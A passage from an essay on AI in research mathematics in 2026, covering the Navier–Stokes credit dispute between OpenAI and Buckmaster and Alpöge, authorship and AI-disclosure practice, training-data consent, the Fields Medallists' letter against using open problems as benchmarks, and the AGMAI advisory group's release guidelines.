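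Tao's rule makes more sense for ordinary results, because nobody will rush to explain them for the author. Fukui speaks of an "understanding debt", because mathematicians can't apply a method to the next problem until someone knows why it works. He adds that explaining other people's proofs does little for a mathematician's career.

Formalization can add to this debt if people do it badly. In October, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) responded to calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible by warning that a careless effort would probably do "lasting damage". The warning came from seven people who have all worked on Lean and are generally optimistic about AI.

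Three days after the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, to work on explaining it. One of the project's goals is a proof that humans can read.

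## Credit, authorship and training data: the Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians have not agreed how to share credit for work such as explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude produced. The declaration's second threat covers both missing credit and training on papers without consent. Both complaints came up in September 2026, when two groups that had used AI announced results about fluid flow within twelve hours of each other. One group was at OpenAI. The other was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated in a private capacity.

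### Blowup with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, modeled as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists to forecast the weather. A solution "blows up" if the fluid starts moving smoothly but its speed then grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup marks a point where the equations fail as a model. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth the motion, so mathematicians often also study the Euler equations, which leave viscosity out.

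In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of the four statements in the official description settles the problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps moving smoothly. Under statements C and D, some smooth outside force can make a fluid break down. The force must be smooth because otherwise one could push the fluid infinitely hard, which would make the problem too easy.

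A blowup with no force is the stronger result, since C and D allow the force to be zero. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup occurs.

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force could be useful. Tao (2026) describes their method as adding successive small, localized, rapidly varying corrections to an existing solution. The slower part of the flow amplifies each correction exponentially until the correction dominates and the next can be added. By 2023, the pair had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that each correction needed only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely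 many such forces was rough. The remaining task was to make the total force smooth.

### Two accounts of one week

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this task about a year before the dispute, with a great deal of help from language models. They and OpenAI give the following dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth force |
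| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about his work |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system finishes a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations |
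| 6 September | OpenAI has a Lean version, and its researchers speak to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster releases three results and a statement |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes Buckmaster as saying that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" when OpenAI told him what its model had proved. Almost nobody else he knew of was using a smooth force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI at first said the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned during the conversation that a whole team had been guiding the work. He asked whether the model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

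Buckmaster says that during the conversation OpenAI offered either to publish a day after the pair or to let him write the Navier–Stokes paper alone, with an acknowledgement that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He says Alpöge could not be an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster declined both offers.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the contact differently, saying that the company realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and then offered them a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that recognised their priority. The company says that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later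 said more firmly that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

Both sides therefore agree that garbled news of the pair's work prompted OpenAI to start. Even if nothing else leaked, this news gave OpenAI an advantage, because a company that thinks a famous problem has just been solved has good reason to believe that its own model can solve it too, and to pay for the attempt. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

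The similarity of the two methods is weaker evidence. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters that the company had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. But the forced problem is in the official description, and OpenAI says it gave each version to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

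Two groups can also reach the same result through AI without a leak. Scientific American reports that two teams submitted proofs of the same result in theoretical computer science on the same day, both crediting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Members of both teams had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. OpenAI's account is therefore plausible, but only the company has the records that could confirm it. The most useful would be the 2.7 million messages its agents exchanged while working on Navier–Stokes, which should show where the idea of using the force came from.

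### The unforced proof

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that they used AI heavily and supplied a Lean version. The proof starts with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls the paper "technically human-readable" but thinks it still needs a proper write-up. A companion paper with Matei Coiculescu, on the unforced Euler equations, is easier to read. OpenAI had announced its own unforced Euler proof in September.

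The November proof also changes who deserves credit for the earlier ideas. Tao describes its strategy as one of the expected ones, and it resembles work that Thomas Hou and Guo Luo began in 2013, when they simulated a blowup in a cylinder and then accounted for every possible numerical error. A fair history of the unforced result would probably start with their work, while one of the forced result would start with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had deliberately avoided computers.

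### What the declaration would have required

Neither side had to follow the declaration, but its recommendations are specific enough to compare with what each did in September:

| Recommendation | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose tools and computing | Published the number of agents, the hours and the amount of text generated, but did not name the model | Named the language models they had used |
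| Find and credit the sources of a result | Left Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa out of the first version of the paper | Credited them with the basic idea |
| Answer for correctness and adequacy | Supplied a Lean proof | Supplied Lean proofs, and apologised for the writing |

OpenAI disclosed far more about resources than it had in May, when it published no cost for the unit distance proof. About 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for 50 hours. About 10,000 then worked on Navier–Stokes, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents had started. OpenAI also said that its staff had moved agents from other problems, shown them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. This account matters for credit because it shows that people made important choices during the work.

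The missing citations are the clearest example of the second threat. The mathematician Emily Riehl (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's original paper did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that the company replaced it on the day of the announcement with a version one page longer. Under the declaration, the human authors are responsible for complete citations, so they could not have blamed the model. The Lean proof could not have revealed the omission, because a proof assistant does not check the bibliography. On Silicon Reckoner, Harris complained of an "abusive failure to cite a relevant reference" in the first problem of *Ten advances*, another OpenAI paper.

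Buckmaster and Alpöge did very well on attribution. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster and Alpöge did worse on exposition. Buckmaster said their Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop" and explained that they had published early because of OpenAI. By his own account, the paper did not meet the declaration's standard, which makes authors responsible for the "adequacy" of an argument as well as its correctness.

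No recommendation covers the main grievance. The working group did not consider what a company should do when it hears that mathematicians are close to a result, or whether it may compete with customers who are using its products to reach that result. The section on industry applies to collaborations, but Buckmaster was a customer. A rule for such cases would have to specify when a company must contact the mathematicians. OpenAI contacted the pair only after it had a finished proof, and by then they had little choice but to publish quickly.

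### Companies and models as authors

The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Most publishers have a similar rule, based on the Committee on Publication Ethics' position that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that can do research independently, and concludes that scientists who use them must supervise them, accurately disclose what the systems contributed, and answer questions from colleagues and the public.

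The two leading companies have each departed from this model. The paper on the unit distance problem lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Bubeck's reason, given in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), is that the whole company produced the result and it would be wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". Anthropic instead lists Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine reported in November in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

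Bubeck's reason is a fair objection to naming only the few people who wrote prompts and checked the answer, but not a good reason to name nobody. Particle physicists have the same difficulty with their largest experiments and solve it by listing every member, sometimes thousands. A company can correct a paper and be liable for it, so it meets the responsibility test better than a model does. But a reader with a question about one lemma needs to know which person understands it.

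Harris does not think logic can settle who counts as an author. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he calls the declaration's rule a political statement and adds that several mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI system could sometimes deserve authorship. In the comments on his blog, he compares such a system to the train that took him from New York to Philadelphia, which did most of the work, though nobody suggested that he pay his fare to the train.

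One reader objected that politics cannot change the meaning of some words. The reader argued that people used the word "fall" before robots existed, yet whether a robot can fall is not a political choice. The reader thought that denying authorship to a system that had proved a theorem and written an original paper by itself would be as illogical as denying that a robot can fall.

This is a good argument if "author" only means whoever produced the text. In mathematics the word also means the person who answers for the text and receives the reward, and these roles used to go together. The declaration's rule makes most sense as a decision to keep them together. Harris concedes that others may decide differently, and advises mathematicians who feel strongly about it to lobby the editorial boards of journals.

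### How many papers disclose AI use

The best available count is small but careful. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new arXiv paper in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Of the 152 papers:

- 85 (55.9%) had no statement about AI;
- 53 (34.9%) disclosed that the authors had used AI for the mathematics;
- 8 (5.3%) disclosed only other uses, such as editing the language;
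- 6 (3.9%) stated that the authors had not used it.

About 40% of the papers disclosed some use of AI. Quanta Magazine put the share of new mathematics papers that disclose AI contributions at about half by late November. The two figures cover different sets of papers, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. De Bie thinks his count underestimates actual use. A reader cannot tell whether AI was used in the 85 papers that don't mention it.

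De Bie also emailed the 152 papers' authors and asked them to add or improve a statement. He received 33 replies, some written by AI. Several promised to add a statement, but others refused to name the model they had used.

Many disclosure statements are also too vague to be useful. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how a journal asked one of them for an opinion on a paper by a prominent author. He came to suspect that AI had written all of it. The paper disclosed that its author had prepared it with the help of AI, but this could equally have meant light editing or generating the whole paper from a single prompt.

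They then ask why it matters whether a human or a machine wrote a paper, if either could have written exactly the same one. They answer that the mathematics would be equally good, but we would learn less about the author from the paper. Journals and universities have long treated a paper as evidence that its author understood the work, and have awarded prestige and jobs on that basis. A precise disclosure restores some of this evidence. De Bie recommends that authors state which model they used, which theorems or sections it contributed to, and what it did there. He also recommends that they disclose money or early access from AI companies, which the declaration does not expressly mention.

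OpenAI's October release was uneven in what it disclosed. Leech and colleagues report that the company claimed solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given the model. That gave the number of attempts, which critics had requested in May, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Springer told the editors of De Bie's journal that it would require an AI disclosure statement with every new submission by the end of the year. According to The Aperiodical, arXiv already bans authors for one year if they clearly have not checked what a language model wrote, and afterwards accepts their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. This rule enforces the declaration's demand for human responsibility more effectively than the declaration can, but it does not catch authors who check an AI's work carefully and do not disclose it.

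### Credit for explaining

Gowers agrees with nearly all of the declaration's advice to individuals, but doubts the instruction to "affirm the humanity of authorship". He cites the unit distance problem, for which humans supplied the background mathematics and did "a wonderful job" of explaining the proof. Nobody has credited a human with the solution, and he thinks nobody should.

Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, solves problems it finds there and formalizes its own solutions. Nobody would doubt the results, so a human would have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers does not see why mathematicians should call such results a threat to their values. He notes that stars are not named after astronomers, and suggests that theorems without owners might be no more of a problem.

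Suppose person A gets a language model to solve an important problem with one prompt, and person B works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks B should get "the lion's share of the credit", in the form of the gratitude people feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook. Rewarding B gives people a reason to keep learning. Gowers's main fear is that mathematicians will stop acquiring expertise if machines solve the problems, and that a growing literature will then have no readers.

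The Navier–Stokes results support part of this. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians said they were not learning much from the solution. Somebody still had to do B's work, and it would have been odd to reward only the company that paid for the computing.

But the scheme leaves out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who contributed the idea that made the proof possible without prompting the model or explaining its proof. A person C who supplied the idea years earlier has a stronger claim than A, and perhaps than B. Gowers wants authors to credit the ideas that AI may have used, but he expects this to matter less as ownership of results breaks down. If mathematicians stop rewarding C, they weaken the incentive to publish a promising strategy before it has fully succeeded.

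Responsibility also does not disappear as completely as in Gowers's thought experiment. OpenAI's proof had passed Lean's checks when the company released the paper with citations missing, and only a person could be expected to correct that. Gowers himself raises a further problem when he asks why a future model should not explain proofs as well as B does, and he admits that he cannot be sure it won't.

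### Consent to the use of papers as training data

Copyright and authors' choice of licence determine how far authors can already insist on the consent and opt-outs that the working group asks for.

Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not its ideas, so anyone may restate a proof in new words. Training a model on the paper is a separate legal question because developers have to copy the text first. A 2019 European Union directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. In the United States, whether the copying is legal depends on whether a court considers it fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that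 keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

Authors who post on arXiv choose from several licences. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses the most restrictive one, which gives arXiv a perpetual, non-exclusive right to distribute the work. Authors keep the copyright, and the licence itself gives AI developers no permission. arXiv also offers Creative Commons licences, some of which allow commercial reuse if the user credits the author. Lawyers still disagree about whether this condition applies to what a trained model writes.

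Gowers thinks the recommendation is outdated because it suits a time when people read mathematics in journals. Once a paper is on arXiv, he writes, "one can hardly ask for it not to be used as training data". A clause in a publishing agreement would protect only the few papers that never appear as preprints. He also asks what right the developers are violating. Mathematicians are delighted when a colleague learns from their papers, so they need a special reason to object when a machine does the same. The two reasons he can imagine are fear for the profession and fear that skill in mathematics will make AI systems more dangerous in other ways.

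He is right that publishing agreements are the wrong tool for most papers. But an author can make a paper public without agreeing to every use of it, and arXiv's most restrictive licence reflects this. EU law also lets authors ask, by reserving their rights, that a paper not be used for training, although a reservation made today does not affect models already trained on it.

The comparison with a human reader is less convincing. A colleague who builds on a paper is expected to cite it, which gives the author credit. A model may reproduce the idea without naming the author, and a company may sell access to the model. So an author can welcome human readers and still object to training, without holding any view about whether machines should get better at mathematics.

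Even so, consent would protect authors less than the working group hopes. If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had withheld every paper from training, OpenAI's agents could still have read the papers, or someone else's summary of the strategy, online. A complete list of references was worth more to the two mathematicians than a right to refuse. Harris has tried to claim a broader right by forbidding anyone to formalize his work, though he admits he has no real power to enforce this. One of his readers replied that formalization only rewrites a result in another language.

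Consent matters most for unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Gowers's point that preprints are already public does not apply to drafts. The declaration demands consent for the use of "material" in general, but the sample licensing agreements and opt-outs it proposes mainly suit published papers. The AI product's terms and settings determine what happens to a draft, and a mathematician accepts them long before there is a paper to license.

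## Open problems as benchmarks: the Fields Medallists' declaration

The declaration's third threat is that hiring and funding may come to reward AI use for its own sake. The fifth is that companies and their tools may come to determine what mathematicians study. Both were mostly forecasts in June. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medallists made the fifth more specific by objecting to companies' use of open problems as benchmarks, which are tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems.

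### Ten results for $2,000

OpenAI had been doing this openly for months. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had produced the arguments. The paper explained that OpenAI tests its models on open research problems during development.

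The problems range from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. In one, every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. Six points are enough for two colours, and 17 for three. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of k, which settled Erdős problem 183.

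OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost an outside customer about $2,000 in computing, or $200 each. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems and publish the successes. OpenAI's staff wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalized them in Lean.

OpenAI expressed "deep respect" for the signatories of the Leiden Declaration but followed only half of their rule on authorship. It took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but declined to credit the proofs to humans because that would misrepresent how the results came about.

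### The Medallists' argument

The Medallists' letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), starts from a concession. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, and they don't question the proofs. They argue as follows:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
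2. Famous problems used to be a good proxy, because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. Problems also train people. Supervisors often suggest a problem to a student mainly for the skills the student will develop.
4. AI can now supply the solution without the rest of this process. Companies often announce it in a rush, with no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work.
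5. Ideas that come from AI stay lifeless unless mathematicians take them up. Mass production of "true/false" statements could therefore "destroy fertile ground" and break the chain by which mathematicians pass on what they know.

They conclude that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned" and expect other scientific and creative professions to face the same problem. But they think AI could speed up genuine understanding, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology.

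The letter is much less specific about what should happen next. The Medallists write that mathematicians, companies and society must address the issues urgently, but they neither ask the companies to stop nor set conditions for continuing. Haste is probably one reason. Tao, one of the 25, explained that the letter grew out of a week of discussions, and regretted that there had been no time to consult people as widely as the Leiden group had.

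Mathematicians still signed quickly, and the letter had more than 7,200 signatures after five days and nearly 8,000 by 22 September. Tao's name attracted attention because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao by then had mixed feelings about the video and thought AI companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

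### What changed between June and September

Both declarations place understanding above a stock of correct answers, criticize rushed announcements and missing citations, express concern about students, and invite anyone to sign.

The Medallists' main objection is new, because it could apply even to a company that followed every Leiden recommendation. If a company released a correct proof with a full bibliography, a Lean file and a complete tool disclosure, the Medallists could still object that people would have learned more by solving the problem themselves. They fear that companies will take the questions researchers have already chosen, whereas the Leiden group feared that researchers would choose questions to suit AI.

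The Medallists also left out much of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Their letter contains no warning about errors in AI proofs, and such a warning would fit badly with its opening concession. It also doesn't mention consent to the use of papers as training data, proprietary tools, military uses or the environment. The third threat is almost entirely missing, since the Medallists discuss how students learn but not who gets hired or funded.

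### Does a solved problem stop being useful?

Two days before the letter, Tao described the harm more precisely, writing that companies are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that even a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. OpenAI's own account of the Navier–Stokes work supports the point about rumours, since the company started because of one. It is much harder to find out whether mathematicians have actually become more secretive.

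The mining comparison is less convincing, because a solution can also open up new problems. OpenAI lists five papers that followed its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, on subjects ranging from repeated distances in grids to the time a computer needs to find the two points furthest apart. However, nine experts explained the disproof on the day it came out. Few AI results get such an explanation, and without it this example might have supported the Medallists.

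One study, *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026), attempted to measure the difference by comparing public accounts of AI results on 11 problems, including Navier–Stokes and several of the ten advances, with 58 papers by humans on the same problems. Ding trained statistical models to recognise six features of a text, mostly from its words and phrases. One model, for example, distinguishes papers that pose open problems from ordinary papers. The differences below are in standard deviations of the human papers' scores on the same problem.

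| Feature | Which texts scored higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining methods | Human | 1.18 |
| Raising new questions | Human | 1.09 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | Human | 0.72 |
| Emphasis on settling the problem | AI | 1.01 |
| Connecting different fields | AI | 0.86 |
| Generality | No clear difference | 0.12 |

This is roughly what the Medallists would predict, but some of it has a simpler explanation. The human papers came from people working on problems that AI later settled or advanced, and an author who has proved only part of a conjecture naturally writes more about limits and remaining questions than one who has proved all of it. Ding also measured how people and companies present results, not whether anyone learned from them, and a company could change its presentation with a better prompt.

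### The replies

Timothy Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the first step of the argument. Some mathematicians work on problems to gain understanding, while others, himself included, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong.

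He does accept that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by listing the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. These have differences 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6), and he understood the subject much better when he met it later in class.

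Gowers tells this story in support of the Medallists, but it also shows a limit to their argument. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but the boy didn't know that, so he still learned from working on it. Solved problems can train beginners who don't look up the answer, but they are much less useful to doctoral students, who are expected to prove something new.

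Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the Medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. He called understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and said that nobody regrets that satellites have replaced the skill of determining longitude.

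The comparison with longitude works only for mathematics that somebody wants to use. Sailors needed to know where they were, and any reliable method would do. Most of the theorems in this dispute have no such users, so if nobody understands a proof, it is hard to say who benefits. Hadari and Koberda go further and argue that human mathematical traditions would be worth sustaining for later generations even if progress no longer depended on them.

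In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) draws an analogy with library shelves, where people looking for one book would often find a better one next to it. Hardly anyone finds books that way now, and Gans says he has not been in a library for decades. His analogy is kinder to the Medallists than Nguyen's because it recognises that removing an inconvenience can also remove something valuable.

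M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the Medallists about understanding but found the letter naive, writing in Proofs and Prompts that nobody should have expected corporations to share mathematicians' goals. He also thought the letter had missed a chance to reform the profession. He argued that departments count papers and journals compete for results, so it would be strange for mathematicians to blame machines for efficiently producing the output their profession has rewarded for decades.

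Doğan is right that the letter does not mention these rewards, which are the part of the problem that mathematicians control. Hadari and Koberda note that Daniel Litt independently reached their conclusion that institutions can no longer take a paper as a sign of its author's expertise. If Litt is right, any tool that writes good papers would harm careers, whatever companies intend. Gowers, who calls Litt one of the wisest commentators on the subject, found considerable overlap between his own post and Litt's essay of 13 September, *A beginning for mathematics*.

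### The Advisory Group

OpenAI responded to the letter by asking several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, AGMAI for short, which has nine unpaid members:

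- François Charles (ENS-PSL, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study and GSSI)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford)
- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

Hairer is the only one of them who was among the 25 original signatories. Wood told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026) that the group would advise any AI company that wants advice. The group publishes its recommendations but has no power over what a company does with them.

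On 21 September, the day the group introduced itself, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model behind the company's Navier–Stokes proof had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company gave no details of the results, and the group's urgent first task was to advise it on how to release them.

Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, admits that nine people cannot represent the whole profession, and that companies may ignore their advice or use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor standards after refusing to explain what better ones would be. In a comment, Jerome Buzzi replied that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested.

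The group collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks for the usual preprint, journal submission and talks when at least one mathematician fully understands a result. It makes a longer list of requests for results that nobody understands yet. OpenAI released its papers a week later, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the company drew on this advice. The table compares the main requests with what OpenAI did, using counts by Leech and colleagues.

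| The group's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Called it important to continue |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and is looking at alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
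| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published the number it attempted |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Pay for work on human understanding, and let existing non-profits distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI met the requests that required little of it and rejected the one that would have changed its research. The group had put that request at the top of its document and added that it did not endorse using open problems as benchmarks. OpenAI said it refused because such tests help it develop better tools for scientists. This is a fair reason for testing a model on mathematics, but not for testing it on the problems mathematicians most want to solve themselves. First Proof's organisers had shown that contributors can supply new, unpublished questions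 for testing models.

The advice still made a difference. OpenAI had announced results in September without any papers, but two weeks later outsiders could read the papers and see how often the model had failed. They also learned that counterexamples, which Gowers had thought easiest for a machine, made up only 21% of the successes.

### Unequal access

The clearest inequality is between people inside the companies and everyone else. OpenAI had not yet released the model behind the October papers when it published them, so outsiders could not use the model even to study its results.

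Such a lead may not last long. Astra was an internal model in August, and by October First Proof's organisers could test it cheaply. OpenAI has also promised 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Liam Price settled his Erdős problem with a model that any subscriber could use. For released models, the evidence does not support the fear that only rich departments will be able to take part.

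But a short lead is enough to solve the best-known problems first. A company with a new model can try every famous question before anyone else has the model, as OpenAI did in September. Some mathematicians also get access earlier than others. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has let him try some models early, usually by only a few days, and gives him its Pro models free, but has never paid him.

Companies also fund people who evaluate their products. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof, and that part of the money went to research grants for its referees. The organisers were unpaid and the grading was blind, so there is little reason to distrust the grades. The arrangement is still an example of what the working group feared, because the main independent test of AI in mathematics depends on funding from the companies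 it tests.

### Students and hiring

The only evidence on students and hiring is testimony. At a press conference on 23 July, during the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high-school reporter asked each prizewinner what they would tell students who feared that AI would narrow their future in mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found that many mathematicians there still expected AI to complement human talent.

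Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields Medallists, was less confident. According to Weinreich, he stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career, and then announced a leave from academia to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Established mathematicians have less to lose, and Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". He has used it to prove theorems, proofread exams and understand ideas better.

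An experiment from July suggests why young researchers are worried. Ronnie Cheng had finished an ordinary, specialised paper on combinatorial structures called matroids. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the problem to Danus, an AI system that had no access to the paper, and Danus produced an equivalent proof. Committees judge junior mathematicians largely by papers like this one. A single case cannot show how often AI could do the same, but it supports Litt's point.

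In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what to do. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work changes, and that universities and funders prioritize students and early-career researchers. The participants encouraged departments to start changing how they review and hire people now, and warned that this would temporarily add to staff workloads.

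None of this testimony quite matches the working group's prediction that committees would reward AI use for its own sake. The more common fear is that committees will no longer be able to tell who is good. Weinreich, who argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, even wants departments to reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid it and to give their papers more weight in promotions. That would protect people who refuse the tools, but it would also make careers depend on something other than the quality of the work, and committees could not easily check who had complied.

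### Who decides what is interesting?

Gowers responds to the fifth threat by arguing that mathematicians keep the power to decide what is interesting, since a company that solves a problem cannot make them care about the answer. This argument has considerable merit. OpenAI chose Erdős problems and a Millennium Prize Problem for its announcements because mathematicians had already made them famous, and the unit distance result impressed people largely because Gowers and other experts vouched for it.

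Weinreich starts from almost the same premise. He describes mathematicians as a self-governing community that can change its own incentives, and rejects the idea that they must use AI to keep up. By late September about 700 people had joined the Association for Human Mathematics, which grew out of an early draft of his essay. Opponents of AI would be unlikely to organise like this if they thought companies already controlled the subject.

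But mathematicians may not be able to use this power freely. According to Leech and colleagues, the October papers include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. Mathematicians can ignore the ranking more easily than they can ignore that somebody has settled the question they were working on.

This has happened to Gowers. His group in Cambridge studies how people find proofs, partly in the hope of teaching computers to do the same. Language models learned to prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, and Gowers writes that one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. No company had asked the group to change direction. He still finds the question interesting and can keep studying it, but a doctoral student whose thesis problem appeared in the October papers would probably have had to find another one.

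## The advice to governments: hype, regulation and public computing

The working group worried that mathematical results of this kind would impress governments too much. Its advice to policymakers on the subject is two sentences long, under the heading "Don't believe the hype". The news agency AFP made the phrase the centre of its report, which ran in a Malaysian newspaper as The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. AFP combined the advice with a passage from the list of threats. Together, these two parts of the declaration make three claims:

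- Technology companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.
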